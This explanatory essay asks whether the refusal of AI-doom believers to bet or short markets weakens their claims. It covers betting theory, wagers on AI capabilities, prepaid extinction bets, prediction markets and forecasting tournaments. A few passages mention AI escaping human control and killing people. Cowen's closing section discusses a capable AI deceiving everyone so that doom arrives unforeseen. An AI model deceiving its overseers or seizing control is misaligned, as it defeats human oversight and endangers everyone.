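# Does refusing to bet or short markets undercut claims of AI doom and short AI timelines?

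## Why a refusal to bet is taken as evidence, and what bets on AI progress have shown

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) predict that it may kill everyone, and some predict that it will remake the economy within a few years. Critics, many of them economists, challenge them to put money on it, and argue that anyone who refuses does not fully believe the prediction. A believer could bet against a sceptic, short an asset (take a position that gains when its price falls), or borrow and spend now, at a cost that depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Those who receive the challenge reply that a bet on extinction cannot pay its winner and that markets cannot price an event that would end them.

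The challenge to bet often conflates two separate predictions. The doom claim is that AI has a substantial probability, often written p(doom), of killing everyone or nearly everyone. The short-timeline claim is that AI able to transform the economy will arrive within about ten years. Someone can expect such AI by 2033 and think it will go well, or expect it in 2060 and think it will be fatal.

People inside the AI industry now make the doom claim. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of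 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these people mean literal extinction, while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton called all such numbers gut feelings. This vagueness is part of why critics want something firmer than a stated number.

### The argument that bets reveal belief

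The economist Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University gave the argument its slogan in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Nate Silver, a forecaster then writing for the New York Times, had offered to bet one of his critics on Barack Obama's re-election, which Silver's model favoured at 3-to-1 or 4-to-1. The newspaper's public editor thought the offer unseemly. Tabarrok replied that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest forecaster, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. Suppose a pundit announces a 75% chance but privately thinks it is 40%, and has to stake $3 to win $1, the odds that fit 75%. He expects to lose $1.40 per bet, while a pundit who believed the 75% would expect to break even. Tabarrok also addressed the worry that a bet gives the forecaster an interest in the result. If the model's odds are right, they are fair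 to both sides of the bet, so Silver could toss a coin to choose his side.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, treated willingness to bet as an ethical matter as well as a signal. He wrote in *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) that he used to think people who bet were fools, but had come to think people who don't bet are knaves. His Bettor's Oath, which the forecasting site Metaculus has reproduced, is milder. Anyone who takes it promises, when challenged, to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant". Someone who declines a bet therefore breaks the oath only if they also refuse to soften or withdraw the claim. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, feared that the norm would become a tax on ideas, and preferred to treat people's investments as their real bets. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax falls on people who think out loud and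 then refuse to back down when listeners object.

Robin Hanson, an economist and an early advocate of betting markets, goes further and treats a bet as a kind of argument. The reasoning, in a discussion on his blog Overcoming Bias, is that people already spend time and effort to persuade others, and that betting is a reasonable way to persuade because those who believe more will stake more. Several readers objected that a stake shows at most how strongly someone believes a thing. One compared an engineer who bets that a circuit will work with one who supplies an analysis of it, and thought the bet alone gave no reason to trust the circuit. Another pointed out that nobody stakes more on a belief than a suicide bomber. Both objections are sound, but they don't answer the narrower charge against AI pessimists, which is about whether they believe what they say.

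### What odds reveal, and what they leave open

Betting odds imply a break-even probability, at which the average gain is zero. If a person stakes *s* to win *w* on an event of probability *p*, the average gain is *pw* − (1 − *p*)*s*, which is zero when *p* = *s*/(*s* + *w*). Staking $1 to win $4 breaks even at 1/5, or 20%.

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, made a bet at exactly these odds, staking $60,000 on explosive growth against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms. The fast-growth side wins if US real output per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Using the earlier peak prevents a rebound from a recession from counting as growth. The population figure includes only humans, even if statistical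 agencies later decide to count AI systems.

If money were the only motive, MacAskill's acceptance would show that he puts the chance above 20%, and Moll's that he puts it below, but neither man's exact estimate. A refusal is equally imprecise. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance would lose an average of 50 cents per dollar staked at 4 to 1, and needs odds better than 9 to 1 to expect a profit. At even odds, only someone who puts the chance above 50% would expect to profit from betting on the event. Most estimates of doom in the news fall between 10% and 25%, so a person who holds one of them and turns down an even-odds bet is being consistent. One of Hanson's readers similarly complained that personal bets default to even odds, which punishes people for exploring ideas that are improbable but would matter a great deal if true.

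The money may also be worth more in one outcome than in the other. Noah Smith, an economics blogger excerpted at length in the post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, argued that a bet fails to reveal belief when it hedges a risk elsewhere in the bettor's portfolio. In the growth wager, if output per person jumps by 15% in a year, Ho's other investments may well have soared, so paying out $200,000 will hurt less than it would today. MacAskill's side would collect when an extra dollar probably matters less, so a purely selfish bettor on that side should want a chance somewhat above 20% before accepting. (MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.) Tabarrok replied to Smith in *Bets and Beliefs* that most bets are hard to hedge because they create a risk that no other asset matches. That is true of his own example, a bet on how an expert will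 answer a question, but less true of a bet on the growth of the whole economy.

### Why a sincere person may decline

A reader of Caplan's 2016 post gave the most common reason for refusing to bet, which is that a person can be confident and still dislike risk. Economists usually answer that people can bet so little that the risk no longer matters. But then the winnings shrink too, and a $100 prize in seven years isn't worth an evening spent negotiating terms. Other people object to gambling itself. From childhood through his twenties, Caplan himself thought of it as playing with matches, until he met Hanson.

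An offer to bet is also information. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that someone's willingness to take the other side is a reason to hesitate, because that person may know something. A pessimist about AI who is offered a bet on economic statistics by a specialist in that field has reason to be wary, even if the pessimist is right about AI.

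The result of a bet can also depend on its wording and deadline. The writer Freddie deBoer, a sceptic about AI, offered to bet that no single occupational category in US labour statistics would lose half its jobs by 14 February 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, pointed out that deBoer might lose on a technicality if some tiny sub-category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years but expected many or all of his benchmarks to be breached within six or eight, which would mean deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about AI.

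Each of these reasons can explain why someone refused a single bet. They are weaker explanations for refusing every bet, whatever its wording, size or odds, and Caplan's ethic has some force against people who do that. So it matters whether people who expect fast AI progress refuse to bet. The record of bets on what AI can do, which both parties live to settle, goes back more than two decades.

### The bets on AI capabilities

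The oldest of these wagers is still open. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, human judges exchange text messages with a computer and a person and try to tell which is which. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules and describes the wager as the first bet of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. According to Kapor's *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI trends, later put the question to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.

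Sceptics did well on bets made in the 2010s. In 2014, when Musk was warning of serious danger within ten years at most, Hanson argued in *AI Boom Bet Offers* that purchases of computer hardware should climb if software were about to take over many jobs. He offered 20-to-1 odds that hardware would not rise from under 2% of the US economy to above 5% by 2025, and one person took the bet for $50. He also staked $1,200 against $100 from the blogger Chris Hallquist that the share of US income going to labour, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025. Those odds favoured Hallquist if he thought the chance of such a fall was better than 1 in 13. On 1 January 2025 Hanson announced that he had won and that he could not find Hallquist. The risk that the other party will disappear is another ordinary reason to avoid long bets.

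The forecasts of Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the opposite result, with Yudkowsky's proving better. Both men work on the risk from advanced AI. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that it will probably kill everyone; Christiano has been more hopeful and expected progress to be smoother. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. No money was involved. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered "1 bit of epistemic credit" if Yudkowsky won. The unit measures how much better one forecaster predicted the outcome than the other. An AI did win gold, and Yudkowsky had given that twice the probability, so he earned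 log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that result.

In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A play-money market on the question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond anything an AI had managed. This makes the medal less significant as news in 2025, but it is no defence of the 2021 forecast, which had put the chance of a gold medal at less than 1 in 12.

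Caplan's exam bet went wrong for him even faster. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet Barnett $500 at even odds in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by 30 January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan explained that he relied on base rates, and that at least 95% of heavily promoted technologies disappoint. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, with the terms adjusted for expected inflation, and agreed that Caplan's heirs would keep it if either man died before the end. Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he admitted that base rates had failed him but did not concede, since he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that he then tried an exam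 for a new course, which could not have been in the training data, and GPT-4 got the top mark in the class.

Caplan concedes in *What a Bet Shows* that a single bet proves little, and compares a long record to a tennis ranking. Barnett writes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row by the time of their bet. But someone who regularly bets against dramatic events can win many times in a row and still miss the technology that changes everything, as one of Caplan's readers warned when he announced the terms. Caplan's streak was evidence of good judgement about ordinary questions, but AI progress was not an ordinary question.

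Barnett had been on the wrong side of an earlier bet. In April 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* to counter what they saw as alarm about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across the board. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by the start of 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Another was a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware. By February 2025 traders on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. Nine months after the offer, Barnett was betting against Caplan that AI progress would be rapid, so his willingness to bet had not tied him to one camp.

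Elon Musk is the clearest case of a believer who did not answer a challenge to bet. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, challenged him to a wager on AGI with a list of tests, one of which was turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and others brought the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not reply (Marcus and Wadhwa 2022). Two years later Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet against that too, and that an investor proposed raising the sum to $10 million. "Probably" means more than 50%, so even odds should have appealed to Musk if he meant what he said. He cannot use the usual defence of people with low estimates, that even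 odds are unfavourable to them. But $500,000 is a trivial sum to him, so his silence in 2022 could equally mean that he had been speaking loosely or that he was busy and had nothing to gain.

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. Brundage therefore breaks even only if his chance of winning is 20/22, or about 91%. Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film or learning a new video game. Two need professional skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre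 books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting proofs into checkable form. For Brundage to win, the judges must accept at least one of the books, screenplays or discoveries, because the remaining tasks total only seven. As of December 2026, the bet has a year to run and the judges have not ruled.

Money also has little to do with many of these wagers. Marcus and Brundage each promised to donate the full amount whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. Marcus asked readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds, which is fair, because accepting them implies only that he puts his chance of losing below 91%. The growth bet has no escrow and rests on reputation, and Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their reputations. These people mainly risked their standing, which matters to a public figure but hardly at all to an anonymous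 employee.

### How far the record reaches

It is false that people who expect fast AI progress will not bet on it. Kurzweil, Barnett, Brundage, and MacAskill and his partners all did, and Brundage accepted terms that only a very confident person should take. The results favour them from about 2021 onward, after a decade in which Hanson could win by betting on continuity. But these bets are not a random sample. As the Columbia blog post points out, the public hears about some bets and not others, and we cannot tell from a few memorable ones how often believers are right. They are better evidence that several confident sceptics misjudged the speed of AI between 2021 and 2023.

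These bets are much weaker evidence about extinction. Before the olympiad result came in, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He expected it to reveal little about deep facts of intelligence. The case for human extinction needs further premises, chiefly that people will fail to control such systems and that uncontrolled systems will kill them, and a mathematics contest doesn't test either one. Christiano has since grown more worried about losing control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

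Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a bet closer to their real disagreement. Yudkowsky suggested one on whether the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended, which he considered likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, and that any payment to Yudkowsky would have to come on the eve of the catastrophe, under somewhat arbitrary conditions. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky has bet on the end of the world itself only in a 2017 wager with Caplan, in which the optimist pays first, as Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

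## Betting on extinction: prepaid bets, prediction markets and tournaments

A pessimist can't profit from an ordinary bet on human extinction at any odds, because if the pessimist wins, nobody is left to pay or collect. Even someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone can only lose money by making such a bet. Caplan avoids this problem with the prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays more if the world survives.

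### The 2017 bet and its arithmetic

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if machines have permanently taken over and spared only a few thousand people. He also wins if somebody who controlled an AI used it to end the world on purpose.

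Let *p* be the chance that the world ends in time, and *r* the real interest rate. Yudkowsky gains $100 now. With probability 1 − *p* he has to pay $200 thirteen years later, which is worth 200/(1 + *r*)¹³ in today's money. He breaks even when these are equal on average:

100 = (1 − *p*) × 200/(1 + *r*)¹³, so *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

With a real interest rate of zero, the break-even probability is 50%. At 2% it is about 35%, and at 5.5% it is about zero, because $100 invested at 5.5% above inflation doubles in 13 years without the bet. Caplan himself described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

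The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's announcement how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. The objection is serious because extinction cancels every debt. A pessimist choosing between Caplan's $100 and a bank's $100 should therefore take the cheaper loan. The pessimist's *p* affects whether to borrow at all, but not which lender to use. Someone who can borrow elsewhere at 3% above inflation should turn Caplan down even if they are certain of doom.

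It is just as hard to infer Caplan's beliefs about doom from his side of the bet, because shares and bonds would be as worthless as Yudkowsky's promise if everyone died. An investor who expects to earn 2% elsewhere should prefer 5.5% from Yudkowsky, even if they think the chance of doom is 30%, as long as Yudkowsky can be trusted to pay.

Yudkowsky also said at the time that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had never lost a bet. His partly joking reason for asking Caplan to bet on the world's survival was to exploit Caplan's luck. Another reader pointed out that $100 over 13 years is too little to prove anyone's sincerity.

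A reader of the same announcement reported an older bet with Yudkowsky. The reader paid him $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of that outcome is 1%. This bet is better evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than the one with Caplan, since no bank lends on such terms, although $10 is a very small stake.

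### Dearer bets with shorter deadlines

For nine years nobody else took Caplan's terms. In 2026 he paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will repay $500 plus inflation if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. That would give Caplan a real return of roughly 20% a year. If the market rate is 2%, Colburn breaks even only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 at about 46%. Caplan thought this a much better deal for himself than the first bet, but added that pessimists should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

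Colburn is probably the Greg Colbourn who made a much larger bet two years earlier with Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) explains the terms. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. This too works out at about 21% a year. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to be fatal, and in the discussion he put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. At those odds, the bet was close to fair for him, ignoring interest.

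Grilo's calculation shows that an optimist's main worry about such a bet is whether the other side will pay. He put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, so it barely affected the result. Shares earning 5% a year would have multiplied his money by 1.2 by January 2028, while the bet would double it if Colbourn paid. To match the return on shares, he needed at least a 60% chance of being paid, and he guessed the chance was 90%.

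*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom* (bruce, 2025) describes a third arrangement, made in March 2025. In it, bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised in return to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion people are alive on that date. This threshold is fairer to a pessimist than Caplan's, because a catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity would cancel the debt. The implied interest is again about 21% a year. The template was meant to make such promises easier to enforce in court.

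### Why believers decline

Most objections to prepaid bets concern the money. One is that the pessimist has to keep enough to repay. To be sure of having $200 in 2030 at a 2% real return, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017. He received $100, so he would have had $55 less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. This, too, is true whatever his *p*. Commenters on Grilo's post report that Yudkowsky raised this objection to Colbourn's bets, and one of them argued that Colbourn would do better to give the money to PauseAI himself than to lock up twice as much that he expected never to see again.

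The objection fails if the pessimist plans to repay out of later earnings, or has assets that are hard to sell. Colbourn, for example, said that he could sell a rental house if he lost, that his riskier investments might more than double if the world survived, and that money for PauseAI was worth far more in 2024 than in 2028. Caplan answers more generally that the pessimist gets extra spending money for the last days. How useful that money is depends on how much warning the pessimist has. A person with three good years left can enjoy $250, but someone who expects a sudden takeover may not know which years are the last good ones.

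Ordinary loans may also be cheaper. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Grilo's post, thought Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it away and repay about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on cryptocurrency cost about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate wouldn't rise. Even so, he was paying about twice the going rate. He admitted his main motive was to signal how seriously he took the danger, and said he would have preferred an opponent who dismissed it. Several people disliked this. If believers accept losing terms for the publicity, their bets show what they will pay for attention rather than what they believe.

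Caplan uses the point about cheap loans against his critics. He argues that pessimists who took their view seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But a moderate estimate of doom justifies very little extra borrowing. If the real interest rate is 2%, someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years, about what Hubinger says publicly, would break even by borrowing $100 today and repaying about $135 in ten years. That is a rate of 3.1% a year, about one percentage point more than without the belief, and most unsecured loans charge more than 3.1%. Caplan's argument works against the few people who are nearly certain of doom by 2030.

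The optimist faces the opposite difficulty, because the pessimist may not pay. One of Caplan's readers suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his belief. The more sincerely someone expects the world to end, the less reason they have to save for repayment. One sceptic on Grilo's post was wary of betting for this reason, since it seemed irrational for anyone to accept such a bet in good faith. Collateral would solve this, but the pessimist couldn't use the money while it was set aside, which brings back the first objection. Colbourn said he was willing to bet up to $250,000, far more than anyone had yet arranged with him, but that guaranteeing the payment was proving quite difficult. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable.

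A pessimist can lose a bet on doom by setting the deadline too early. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes a pessimist who bets on collapse by 2030, sees an economic boom instead, pays up, and dies in 2032. Its writer thinks the biggest obstacle is social, because people who visibly arrange their lives around the apocalypse look unserious to the officials and funders they hope to persuade. The writer recommends betting on intermediate events. A reader commented that someone who sees a 95% chance of the end should still plan for the other 5%, when their savings will be useful.

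Many people who worry about AI doom do not expect it by any date close enough to bet on. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk at Planned Obsolescence, put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of 2026 at 0.5%, and complained that some people treat "doomers" as committed to predicting a catastrophe in the next five minutes. At 0.5%, a one-year prepaid bet would let her offer about 50 cents per $100 on top of normal interest, which is too little for anyone to bother writing a contract.

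### A bet that pays before the end

Another way to bet is to replace extinction with an outcome that leaves someone alive to collect. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a wager with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and the loser must pay within three months of a clear result.

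Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Reaching four times the 2024 level in 20 years requires growth of 7.2% a year, and he believes his side of the bet would have lost over every earlier 20-year period. Caplan judges the result himself and has promised to count strange production that official statistics miss, such as goods that AI systems make in space for their own purposes.

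If AI first makes the economy boom and later kills everyone, Karnofsky can collect in between, which neither a plain bet nor Caplan's prepaid version allows. But the bet is weak evidence of what he believes about doom, because it pays the same for a golden age as for a disaster. It is also void if either man dies before it settles, so an abrupt extinction pays nothing. By accepting a bet against normality, Karnofsky shows only that he thinks normality is less than certain.

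### Why a market price for extinction means little

A prediction market has the same payout problem as a plain bet, and this distorts its prices. The owner of a share that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by a given date can never collect. The opposite share, which pays $1 if people survive, pays in every outcome in which anyone is alive to spend the money. Traders should therefore buy the second share and sell the first whether they think doom is 1% or 60% likely, so the price of the first falls towards zero.

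The price of a doom share may not fall all the way to zero, because traders have to tie up money to push it down the last few cents. If doom trades at 3 cents and the market closes in three years, a trader who pays 97 cents for the opposite share earns about 1% a year, less than a savings account. The price can therefore stay at 3 cents indefinitely even if no one believes the chance of doom is 3%. If a site lends traders back the money they have tied up, waiting no longer costs them interest, but nothing then keeps the price above zero.

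Sites where people forecast for points have a milder version of the same problem. In figures collected around 2022, Metaculus users gave AI a 1.9% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. No user can earn points for correctly predicting extinction, so the estimate depends on their good faith. They also gave a 3.99% chance that a failure of AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Most people would still be alive to settle this proxy question, so forecasters could reasonably bet real money on it. But an event that kills a tenth of humanity need not resemble one that kills everyone, and someone who believes in a sudden AI takeover would not expect the smaller disaster to happen first.

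A more radical remedy is to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which people forecast one after another, each seeing the earlier forecasts. After every forecast the market stops with a fixed probability. Those near the end get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to the last forecast. If the last forecast is *z*, someone who moved the estimate from *y* to *x* receives

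*z* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *z*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)).

Suppose the estimate of doom is 5% and you raise it to 10%. You gain about 0.021 units if the last forecaster also says 10%, and lose about 0.017 if the last forecaster goes back to 5%. The payment doesn't depend on whether humanity dies. The idea is that the last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and knows more than any of them, so the last forecast can be used in place of the true answer. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything, because no forecast improves on the one before it.

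Srinivasan and his co-authors proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same prior probabilities, and each hold evidence that is independent of the others' evidence given the outcome. Those assumptions suit questions on which different people know different facts, but they fit extinction badly because Yudkowsky and Caplan have read many of the same arguments and disagree about how plausible the idea was to begin with.

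The method is worse without the special design. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) says that a market that pays out on its own final price is a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once settled a market on the results of scientific replications at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. Those prices turned out to be right about 75% of the replications. The paper notes that this isn't evidence for the method, because the traders believed they were betting on the real results.

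### Scoring forecasters against each other

The largest attempt to give people an incentive to forecast extinction well used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). It splits people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and gives each person a prize that grows as their forecast approaches the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly, your best strategy is to do the same.

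They acknowledged that this can fail. In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable if all three give it, because nobody gains by switching alone. If Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the game always does the work, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million remains stable. But that depends on the forecasters' character and on their agreeing about what careful work would find. The method rewards agreement, which isn't by itself evidence that a forecast is true.

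Private knowledge is a particular problem in forecasting AI. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't scores better by ignoring it. The paper's solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for a fact in an obscure foreign-language article, but not for something an employee has seen inside an AI company and isn't allowed to disclose.

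In one experiment, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different incentives on questions with known answers. Those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those paid according to the real outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but it cannot show that trying improves forecasts of an event that has never happened.

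The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the method between June and October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range political and economic questions. For dates after 2030, participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted those of the two groups, and the second set of answers determined their reciprocal score. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report these medians for the chance that AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive:

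| By the end of | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

These forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't reflect current opinion. In a later survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. That assumption raised the estimate from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Different timelines therefore explained part of the gap between the groups, but most of it remained.

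The groups had months to debate and financial incentives to persuade each other. Few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A reader quoting the full report in the discussion there said that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with AI risk. Another reader pointed to a separate survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, which is plausible, but nobody had tested them for it.

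People who were better at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, also gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This is weak evidence that lower forecasts reflect greater skill, because the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters; they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting with one another for years, so they can earn better reciprocal scores by knowing one another's opinions.

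By the second half of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, experts more than superforecasters. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extrapolated existing trends.

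The institute then found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about risk by the end of the century. On this evidence, a good short-run record is no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or either figure to a much higher one.

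## Shorting the market, buying puts, and how believers invest and save

Someone who expects AI to go badly can bet against the market through stock and options exchanges on any working day, without finding a private opponent such as Caplan or Grilo. These trades can pay out long before anyone knows whether humanity will survive. Cowen has argued since 2024 that people who predict doom should therefore short the market, and that their excuses for not doing so count against them.

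### Cowen's challenge

In October 2024 Cowen listed ten such excuses in a Marginal Revolution post, *Effective Altruists and finance theory*. He called them "first-order wrong", meaning that people use them to dismiss the question without thinking further, and he left readers to work out the errors. Some are easy to refute. "Why should I have to gamble?" is a poor answer from someone who already stands to lose from an AI disaster, because a short position reduces that person's risk. Not knowing the date makes the bet more expensive but doesn't rule it out, since an investor can buy a new option every year. Three of the excuses are better than Cowen allows: the end may come too suddenly for anyone to collect, money is of little use if the world is ending, and things may go wonderfully if it doesn't end.

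Cowen was equally struck that nobody had told him they would study finance and look for a workable short, or that they would soon ask an AI how to do it. He also treated market prices as investors' collective judgment of the predictions, and he saw no support for the predictions in those prices.

A second post that month, *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, responded to the claim that doom will come as a complete surprise because a capable AI would deceive everyone. Cowen wrote that if prices never fall beforehand, then no earlier event will have persuaded even the investors whose trades move the market. In his view, people who expect such a surprise are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading. He asked why anyone should hold the view today if twenty more years of evidence will convince nobody else.

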